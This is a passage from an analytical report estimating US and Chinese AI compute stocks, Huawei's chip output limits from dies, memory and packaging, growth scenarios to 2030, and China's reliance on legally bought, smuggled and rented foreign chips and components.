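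Counting by owner gives a similar share. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These figures include the companies' data centres abroad but leave out other American owners, such as SpaceX.

Three-quarters is therefore a reasonable working estimate of the United States' share. At that share, it adds about 25 million H100e in 2026, raising its stock from 15 million to 40 million. These additions average nearly half a million H100e a week, so an infusion of one million would equal about two weeks of American additions.

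These figures count chips sold, some of which are not yet installed. The world had 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 by this count, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Chips delivered to China would also need to be installed.

No single developer has anything like the national total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

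| Developer | Compute in use, millions of H100e | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

The five together used about six million H100e. If installation takes three months, that was less than 40 per cent of the compute then running. Much of the rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts. Even OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training, and the other half to serve its users.

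An infusion of compute is therefore much larger relative to one company's supply than to a country's. A million H100e equaled about a fifteenth of the American stock at the end of 2025, but more than half of what OpenAI used. If Beijing gave all of it to one developer, that company could come much closer to its American rivals in compute than China as a whole would to the United States.

The infusion would also shrink faster relative to OpenAI's compute, which roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, the ratio between the two would halve in less than six months. But leading developers can't outgrow the market indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Within five years they hold about 80 per cent, and after that they can grow little faster than chip production.

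### Checking against spending and buildings

Spending on AI chips and data centres is now nearly $1 trillion a year, or about $30,000 for each of the 33 million H100e. A B300 costs $40,000 and provides 2.5 H100e, or $16,000 per H100e. That leaves a little less than half the money for servers, networks, buildings and power equipment. The split is plausible, although some of the spending pays for buildings whose chips will arrive in later years.

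The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that it has about 14 times the compute of a Huawei site with 81,000 H100e, or about 1.1 million H100e. The American additions of 2026 would fill more than twenty sites the size of Colossus 2. Researchers can locate a good part of this construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

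Compute grows faster than spending because each generation of chips provides more compute per dollar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. Their owners installed 1.6 times as many chips each year, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Hardware costs grew only 1.9-fold a year, so a dollar bought about 30 per cent more compute every year. Epoch AI uses the same 30 per cent figure for AI chips in general. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, so the compute they can add each year grows about 2.2-fold (1.7 × 1.3).

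Power use also grows more slowly than compute. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Compute per watt at the largest sites must therefore have risen by about 40 per cent a year.

The 30 per cent gain per dollar may not last. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that covers most of 2027. In August Nvidia forecast 70 per cent revenue growth for that year, and it has since raised the forecast. If higher prices account for part of the increase, an estimate based on revenue will overstate the growth in compute.

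### Growth and retirement rates

The total compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). It grew about sixfold in 2023, which is one reason the 3.3-fold average since 2022 is too high for a forecast. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth is still slowing, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Rubin chips arrived.

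Adding 33 million H100e to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 makes the stock grow between 2.6-fold and 2.7-fold in 2026. Li (2026) estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. The 4.6× in the title is growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. New chips are better at running agents than their arithmetic speed implies, so an infusion of older chips would lose its relative value for agent work even faster than a count in H100e suggests.

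The retirement rate is much less certain, and Epoch AI notes that the working life of AI hardware is disputed. This uncertainty matters little for the leader's stock, because most of it is new. When additions grow 2.5-fold a year, chips less than two years old make up 84 per cent of all the chips the leader has ever bought, and chips more than four years old make up less than 3 per cent.

Retirement matters more for an infusion because no later purchases replenish it. Owners have little reason to switch off old chips while compute is scarce, as it has been in 2026. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and part of Colossus 2. A retirement rate of 0.15 a year seems sensible, and gives chips an average working life of nearly seven years. Rates between 0.1 (an average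 life of ten years) and 0.25 (four years) would also be defensible.

### What could slow the buildout

Money is probably the main limit after 2027. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at about 3 per cent of US GDP and says it already takes up most of the leading cloud companies' operating profits. Two more years of 70 per cent growth would take it to nearly 9 per cent of today's GDP. Revenue is growing too, with Anthropic's rising from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers have reached $540 billion, so a sudden stop in 2027 would be expensive. But neither the revenue growth nor the commitments guarantee that spending can keep growing by 70 per cent a year.

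Memory is already in short supply. Nvidia warned of shortages in August, and it is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because of cost and limited supply. The three large HBM makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on factories through 2030. Until enough of those factories open, Nvidia has to rely on faster processors for most of its growth.

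Packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one chip, could also fall behind. TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times that of the largest possible die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Larger packages are harder to make, and a single fault can waste everything inside. Later assembly can also cause delays, and the densest Rubin Ultra racks have reportedly been delayed to 2028.

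Electricity shortages and local opposition mostly delay the use of chips that a company has already bought. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expects more than ten in 2027. If it can't connect new sites to the grid, or residents block them, the chips will sit idle. A steady extra delay of three months would make the stock of operating chips about a fifth smaller but wouldn't change its growth rate, which falls only while delays are getting longer. At the cloud company CoreWeave, delays got shorter in 2025, when installation time fell from about three months to a few weeks. The record for power capacity at a single site was still doubling every ten months in September 2026. Local opposition could still lengthen delays, particularly if it spreads to many places at once.

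### Low, middle and high growth

In the low case, spending stays at its 2026 level and chips keep getting 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. American additions would rise from 25 million H100e in 2026 to 55 million in 2029, and the stock would grow about 1.6-fold a year.

The middle case uses Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia, in which additions grow 2.1-fold a year, close to what 70 per cent growth in spending would buy. In this case the stock grows about 2.2-fold a year. In the high case, additions keep growing at the measured 2.5-fold rate, and so does the stock. Allowing for retirements lowers the stock at both the start and the end, so it changes these growth rates very little.

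Faster growth is possible but would take an extraordinary effort. Tripling the American stock in 2027 would require additions to more than triple and spending to rise about 2.5-fold in one year.

With d at 0.15, the half-life formula gives these results for the three cases:

| Case | Leader's stock grows each year | Half-life | Contribution left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6-fold | 13 months | 29 per cent |
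| Middle | 2.2-fold | 9 months | 15 per cent |
| High | 2.5-fold | 8 months | 12 per cent |

An infusion would at first fade slightly faster than in the low case, because the stock would still grow 1.8-fold in 2027 before slowing. Raising the retirement rate from 0.1 to 0.25 shortens the half-life in the middle case only from 9.4 months to 8.0.

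## Estimate what China can produce itself

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to finish 1.5 million in 2026, with the combined compute of 880,000 H100s. The United States adds that much compute in less than two weeks. Part of Huawei's output relies on foreign memory, so the amount China could keep making on its own is smaller.

A finished chip needs processor dies, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three sets the output:

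finished chips = the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages completed)

### Processor dies

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints dies for Huawei on silicon discs called wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. It forecasts 60,000 at the end of 2026 and 80,000 at the end of 2027, and describes these figures as conservative.

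The number of chips this capacity could supply depends on yield, the share of dies that work, which drops exponentially as dies get larger. In Epoch AI's illustration, a factory where 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work would have a yield of only 12 per cent for 800-square-millimetre dies. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, uses dies of roughly 665 square millimetres, and about 18 per cent of them would work at the same defect rate. Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres for the Ascend 950, which would double the yield to 35 per cent.

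About 140 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer. If 50 of them work, a wafer supplies 25 chips, since each chip takes two dies. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At that yield, they would take about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6 per cent of SMIC's expected capacity. Huawei is also building three factories of its own, according to a Financial Times report cited by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

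Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is less sure that dies are plentiful. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he points out that the 950 is slower than the 910C it replaces, and suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. The yield arithmetic fits this explanation, because a company whose factory wastes most of its large dies has good reason to design smaller ones. Most or even all of the dies in earlier Ascends may also have come from TSMC. Dies could therefore become scarce if memory became plentiful.

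### Memory

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has plenty of factory capacity but uses almost all of it for ordinary memory. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, another SemiAnalysis study, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) expect CXMT to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, nearly as many as Micron. Only about 5,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025, but they expect 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese company, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

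CXMT also loses most of its HBM during production. To make each stack, it has to bond eight thin memory dies without cracking or warping any. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35 per cent of the dies pass inspection and 70 per cent of the stacks survive assembly, so only about a quarter of the dies end up in usable HBM. Twelve-layer stacks, which more advanced chips use, are even harder to make.

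CXMT has little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and currently earns a higher margin. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and the prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push the company towards HBM anyway, and they have already allowed for that pressure in their figures. If Beijing pushes less hard than they expect, output will fall short of those figures.

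CXMT may not be supplying much HBM even now. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it ships. Earlier that month, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Huawei had told some customers to find their own HBM.

Prices also suggest a severe shortage. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000. At the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed, the chip offered as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the new price, it offers a little over half as much.

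### Packaging

Packaging is the easiest step for China. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, and US controls do not cover many of the tools. Even so, Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of 910C packages fail. Each failure wastes scarce HBM, and will waste more as Huawei's packages grow.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Memory is the scarcest input, so Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the chips that each source of memory can support. The H100e column is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, which is 0.76 H100e for a 910C and about 0.51 for either version of the 950.

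| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 870,000 |

The small difference from Epoch AI's total of 880,000 comes from rounding.

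Chips with Chinese-made HBM provide about 14 per cent of this compute. The 950PR raises the share that China could sustain with its own memory to 57 per cent, or about 500,000 H100e. The remaining 43 per cent depends on foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, and smuggling may or may not continue.

The figure of 750,000 950PRs and the Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million chips that Huawei expects to ship both come from reports of Huawei's plans. If Downing is right about Chinese HBM, many of the 240,000 950DTs must either contain foreign memory or not exist yet. Removing all of them would lower the 2026 total by only a seventh. A shortage of Chinese HBM would lower forecasts for later years much more, because they depend on its production growing quickly.

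### The predicted fall in output

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to drop from 805,000 chips that year to between 250,000 and 300,000 in 2026. They thought foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025 and that CXMT could make only about two million stacks in 2026. They estimated that Huawei could have made more than five million chips with unlimited memory.

The earlier estimate of two million 16-gigabyte stacks, or 32 million gigabytes, is close to Epoch AI's later estimate of Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs, with 96 gigabytes each, need 23 million gigabytes. Huawei gets only about three-quarters of CXMT's supply, so the total would be about 31 million. This is weak confirmation, however, because Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis.

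The forecast of a fall was wrong for other reasons. The foreign stockpile lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected, and smuggling continued. Most importantly, Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but Huawei intends it for prefill, where bandwidth matters least. The 950PR accounts for half of the units in Epoch AI's estimate.

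Huawei produced about 550,000 H100e in 2025, if an older Ascend 910B counts as half a 910C. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of chips it produced nearly doubled, but their total compute rose only about 1.6-fold because the 950 is slower than the 910C.

### Reconciling the estimates

Published estimates of Huawei's output look further apart than they are, partly because some count chips and others count compute. McGuire uses total processing performance, a measure of computing speed from US export rules. Dividing a chip's score by the H100's gives its compute in H100e, a conversion that works for all the estimates below. The figures for Patel and colleagues and for Epoch AI in 2025 assume the same mix of chips.

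| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | H100e in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | H100e in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 550,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | 190,000 to 230,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 300,000 | 1 million | 630,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 610,000 | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 800,000 | 550,000 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | | | 240,000 | 120,000 |

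McGuire's median case for 2025 is low because he based it on the public estimates he accepted, though he took the high end of them. The US Commerce Department had estimated 200,000 chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans had estimated 300,000 to 400,000. He also cites SemiAnalysis for 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, although Patel and colleagues give nearly that range for 2026 and 805,000 for 2025.

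Epoch AI's total for 2026 falls between McGuire's two cases. Both estimate that Huawei makes only a few per cent as much compute as Nvidia. The figure reaches 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals and about 4 per cent in McGuire's high case. The disagreement over chip counts therefore matters much less for the gap with the United States than for Huawei's growth rate.

These figures are all for performance on paper. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100 in practice, a fifth below its rating of 0.76.

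### Does training need so much HBM?

If models can be trained without HBM, the forecasts above may understate what China could produce. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text, the chip processes many fragments of text at once. Processor speed therefore matters more than memory bandwidth, as in prefill, and SMIC has spare dies. If a quarter of SMIC's expected capacity at the end of 2026 went to the 950PR, the yield figures above would allow 4.5 million chips a year, or 2.3 million H100e. That is more than two and a half times Huawei's total output in 2026.

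This could give China substantial extra pretraining capacity, though probably at a higher cost per unit of useful work. But modern models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they generate many answers and learn from the ones that succeed. Generating those answers needs memory bandwidth, as does serving the finished model to users. A country with many 950PRs and few 950DTs might be able to pretrain large models but not refine or run them on a large scale. CXMT would also have to supply 128 gigabytes of memory for each chip while other buyers are paying record prices for memory.

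Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies can train large models on Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, Meituan succeeded where DeepSeek had failed with R2. The training run would not show that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is unnecessary, since some domestic chips have it.

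### From 2026 to 2028

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would rise from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to around one million in 2028, according to Epoch AI. This would require about eleven times as much usable HBM.

Most of the increase comes from more wafers. Epoch AI treats the SemiAnalysis figures as year-end rates and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore use wafers from when CXMT had barely begun making HBM, and chips finished in 2028 use six to seven times as many. Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 65 per cent as other Chinese designers buy more. To account for the rest of the increase, yields would have to improve by a factor of about 1.8, from 25 per cent to about 45. If yields stayed at 25 per cent, output in 2028 would be between 500,000 and 600,000 H100e.

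The same method gives 400,000 to 500,000 H100e for 2027. That is several times the 2026 figure, but only about enough to replace the chips that used foreign HBM. Unless Huawei makes more 950PRs or finds more foreign memory, its total output may hardly grow in 2027.

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and Huawei into how much HBM each company can use and how much performance each gets per gigabyte. Multiplying the two ratios gives the gap in total output. The table shows Nvidia's figure as a multiple of Huawei's, counting only Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM.

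| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Processing speed per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
| **Total processing speed** | **about 200** | **about 100** |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71** | **32** |

In 2026 the gap in processing speed comes mostly from a shortage of memory. By 2028 Huawei has far more HBM but gets relatively little compute from it, so the bottleneck moves from memory supply to performance per chip. Nvidia's compute per thousand gigabytes of HBM rises from 14 H100e to 37, while Huawei's falls from about 5 to 4. Huawei's falls because its next chip, the Ascend 960, carries much more memory than the 950 but uses the same SMIC process.

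Huawei could also put less memory in each chip. It would then need more processor dies to use the same supply of HBM, and SMIC's output might become the limit.

Memory has improved more slowly than processors, so a lead of three or four years produces a smaller gap in bandwidth than in processing power. The figures 71 and 32 are more relevant to writing answers to users, and 200 and 100 are more relevant to pretraining.

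With the 950PR included, Chinese memory supports about 500,000 H100e in 2026, and Nvidia's lead in processing speed falls from about 200-fold to 46-fold. Its lead in bandwidth falls to about 32-fold, because 750,000 chips with slow memory still have more total bandwidth than 240,000 with fast memory. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 leaves out chips like the 950PR, so it may be too low.

### From 2028 to 2030

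In a rough and deliberately optimistic calculation for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China processes two million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year.

That is at least twelve times the forecast for 2028, and more memory accounts for only part of the increase. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's 2030 production consists entirely of the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications. It assumes the chip provides about 10 H100e per thousand gigabytes of HBM, around two and a half times the 2028 figure. If compute per gigabyte stayed at the 2028 level, the same memory would support only 5 to 7 million H100e.

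The wafer assumption may also be too high. Epoch AI considers a tenfold increase in CXMT's HBM capacity reasonable, and using that instead of an 18-fold increase would give a result of 7 to 10 million. But estimates of CXMT's overall capacity have risen quickly. Patel and colleagues expected 490,000 wafers a month in 2030, while Wang and colleagues now expect 500,000 by the end of 2028.

Even the optimistic result is only 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's expected 2028 output. If Nvidia's output kept growing 2.1-fold a year until 2030, Huawei would make about 3 or 4 per cent as much, roughly the same share as in 2026.

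### The faster roadmap

In September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of its next chips. The 960DT, for training and generating answers, is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that the 960DT is now three quarters ahead of schedule, but that Huawei admitted it could not meet demand. Days later, Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reported that the company had postponed overseas sales.

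Launching the 960DT earlier does not relieve the memory shortage and could make it worse. The chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The HBM in 240,000 950DTs would supply only 80,000 960DTs. Under Huawei's original plan, in which the 960 was twice as fast as the 950, those 80,000 chips would provide a third less compute than the 240,000 950DTs. Total bandwidth would fall by a fifth.

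Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's new roadmap targets seven times the performance over two generations, up from four times in the earlier plan. Some of the gain comes from redesigning the chips for numbers stored in fewer bits. H100e compares chips on eight-bit numbers, so it may miss part of this improvement, although developers who use four-bit numbers would benefit. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip performance and total compute.

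The 960PR may matter more for volume. If it uses lower-bandwidth memory, as the 950PR does, Huawei could keep making large numbers of chips without HBM. At about one H100e each, 750,000 chips a year would add about 750,000 H100e to the forecast of one million for 2028.

Huawei is also working on its own memory. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) describes a design that Huawei will present in February 2027, with a connection twice as wide as the current standard. The wider connection would mainly improve bandwidth, the rate at which data moves. Huawei would still need a factory that could make the design in quantity.

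### LogicFolding

Because SMIC cannot print much denser transistors, Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area and shortens some of the connections between them, which can raise speed and save power. By 2031, Huawei hopes to match the density of a process that TSMC plans to introduce in 2029.

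Huawei is trying folding on phone chips first. It reports that its folded 2026 chip has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41 per cent less power and runs 13 per cent faster. The power and speed gains come from different settings, so a user cannot have both at once.

AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips. At the yields in Epoch AI's illustration, about half of stacks of two phone dies would work (0.7 × 0.7), but only about 1 per cent of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would (0.12 × 0.12). Testing dies before bonding them would avoid pairing a good die with a bad one, but most of the large dies would still be defective. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about ten for a phone chip, and stacking makes the heat harder to remove.

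Huawei does not plan to release an Ascend chip that uses LogicFolding until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chips, which should arrive in 2028, will reportedly stack circuits that are already much denser than Huawei's. LogicFolding is therefore unlikely to affect Chinese output much this decade. It could matter afterwards, when HBM may be less scarce and performance per chip is the main limit.

### Other Chinese designers

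Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production, measured in compute, at about 80 per cent. Cambricon is one of the more promising of the other producers. McGuire calculates that 300,000 of its best chips would provide about 75,000 H100e, or 12 per cent of Huawei's output in his high case for 2025. Baidu, Alibaba and Biren are also increasing production.

Other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon, add less to the national total than their plans suggest because they compete with Huawei for CXMT's HBM. Epoch AI forecasts that they will get 35 per cent of it in 2028. If they used it as efficiently as Huawei does, they would add nearly 500,000 H100e, bringing the national total from Chinese HBM to about 1.5 million.

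### A check from satellite images

Most estimates of Huawei's output start from wafers and memory, but Cottier and Bye started from the buildings at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Signs such as moving fans and water vapour showed which buildings were running.

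Cottier and Bye estimate that three sites, with a total of 170 megawatts of power for computing, hold about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910Bs. Together, these chips have the computing power of an estimated 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

The estimate is only partly independent of Epoch AI's sales figures. Power limits how many chips could fit, but the images do not show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from those figures. By Epoch AI's count, 907,000 910Cs had been sold by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have taken 11 per cent of them by August, which is believable for one of the largest AI data centres in China.

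The result makes the lowest production estimates hard to accept. If Huawei had made only 200,000 chips in 2025, as the Commerce Department said, the 910Cs at Horinger would equal more than half of that year's output. But the result is little help in choosing between higher estimates, because Horinger's chips would be a plausible share of either 700,000 or 1.2 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) traces the site's compute from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. It projects 104,000 in December 2026, when a fourth building should open, and 141,000 in early 2028. Only one further building was under construction in August, and filling it would take about 76,000 950DTs, nearly a third of the number that Chinese HBM can support in 2026. Growth at one site may slow because Huawei is building elsewhere, so this is weak evidence of how fast China's total compute is growing.

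### Low, middle and high growth

All three cases start from the amount of compute that Chinese memory can support in 2026. Including the 950PR, this is about 500,000 H100e for Huawei and 600,000 for China as a whole.

In the low case, Huawei stops making chips without HBM, and its supply of Chinese HBM grows as Epoch AI forecasts. Huawei's output doubles to one million H100e by 2028, growing 1.4-fold a year. It could grow more slowly if CXMT's yields don't improve.

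In the middle case, Huawei also keeps selling 750,000 non-HBM chips a year and switches them to the faster 960PR. Its output reaches 1.75 million H100e in 2028, growing about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach 6.5 million in 2030, slightly below the range for a tenfold increase in HBM capacity.

The high case reaches Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030, which requires growth of about 2.3-fold a year from 2026. China would have to expand its memory factories very quickly, and Huawei would have to deliver the much better chips that Epoch AI assumes.

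China's stock of compute grows more slowly than its output at first, because the existing stock is large compared with annual output. The table starts from two million H100e at the end of 2025, a tenth of the world's 20 million. It adds only chips with Chinese memory and ignores retirements.

| Case | Yearly output grows | Output in 2029, millions of H100e | Stock grows each year, 2027 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
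| Low | 1.4-fold | 1.7 | 1.3-fold |
| Middle | 1.9-fold | 4.1 | 1.6-fold |
| High | 2.3-fold | 7.3 | 1.8-fold |

The American stock's middle growth rate is 2.2-fold, faster than any of these rates for China. China's stock would outgrow the American one only if China's grew at its high rate and the American one at its low rate of 1.6-fold. Even then, the United States would add about 55 million H100e in 2029, more than seven times as much as China.

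## Count the foreign supplies that can stop: chips, components and rented computing

Most of the AI compute that Chinese developers could use at the end of 2025 depended on foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* breaks it down by source:

| Source | H100e | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
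| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with an interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Huawei's Ascend chips make up 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in the Chinese designers' row, and nearly all of them contain foreign memory. More than nine-tenths of the total therefore depended on foreign chips, parts or data centres.

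A companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates the computing that China needs to train and serve its models and also arrives at 2.8 million H100e. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because the demand estimate involves a lot of guesswork and ChinaTalk is confident of its own total only to within an order of magnitude. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100e of chips owned by China. That is close to the customs-based estimate by Bogaart and colleagues, which places two million H100e, a tenth of world compute, in China. The two estimates are not fully independent, however, because both draw on Epoch AI, the source of many of ChinaTalk's chip counts.

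### Nvidia's legal sales from 2020 to 2025

Each time the United States tightened its limits, Nvidia designed a new chip to fit them. The October 2022 rules ended sales of the A100 to China because of how fast it did arithmetic and exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then offered the A800 and H800, which were about as fast at arithmetic as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. A revision in October 2023 ended those sales too, and Nvidia followed with the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of an H200. ChinaTalk counts H20 sales until they were halted in April 2025.

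The table includes the small number of similar chips that AMD sold. It compares each group with the American stock at the nearest year-end. That stock is a rough estimate, worked backwards from 15 million H100e at the end of 2025 by assuming that it grew threefold in 2025 and 3.3-fold in each earlier year.

| Chips | Sold until | Number | H100e | Share of US stock when sales ended | Share of US stock at end of 2026 |
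|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, MI250X | October 2022 | 201,000 | 63,000 | 14% | 0.2% |
| A800, H800 | October 2023 | 238,000 | 155,000 | 10% | 0.4% |
| H20, MI308X | April 2025 | 1,528,000 | 245,000 | 5% | 0.6% |

Many of these chips are probably still running, but they matter much less than they did. The A100s equalled about a seventh of the American stock at the end of 2022, and will equal about a six-hundredth of the stock at the end of 2026, even if none has failed.

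The bans did not reduce the amount of compute China added each year. Legal purchases came to about 155,000 H100e in the year to October 2023. China added roughly 500,000 H100e in 2024 from H20s, smuggled chips and Huawei chips, and more than 900,000 in 2025. Buyers replaced each lost supply with another, and demand was rising everywhere.

The bans may still have worked, since China would presumably have bought more without them and the United States was adding compute even faster. By the same rough reconstruction, China's additions fell from about a seventh of American additions in 2023 and 2024 to less than a tenth in 2025.

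The H100e figure also understates the H20's value for serving users. ChinaTalk notes that the H20's fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at this work, so the 1.5 million H20s could be worth at least 1.5 million H100s, nearly seven times their official 224,000 H100e. The count of 1.5 million looks sound. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts legal deliveries of Nvidia chips in 2024 at roughly one million, which fits a total of 1.5 million by April 2025.

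### Dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung

Huawei's largest foreign supply was a component, the Ascend die. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers, which Huawei bought in 2024, cost about $500 million.

Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that China stockpiled. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China, more than half of the total. Patel and colleagues blame the long warning, since the press had reported on the coming controls for months.

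An Ascend 910C needs two dies and eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so there are enough dies for 1.45 million chips and enough memory for 1.6 million. If a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes, that leaves 1.16 million and 1.3 million working chips, or about 880,000 and 990,000 H100e. These figures cannot be added, because each chip uses both dies and memory. Together, the parts provide up to a million H100e, about twice the compute of all the AI chips China had bought legally. The stacks shipped in December 2024 alone were enough for about 530,000 H100e.

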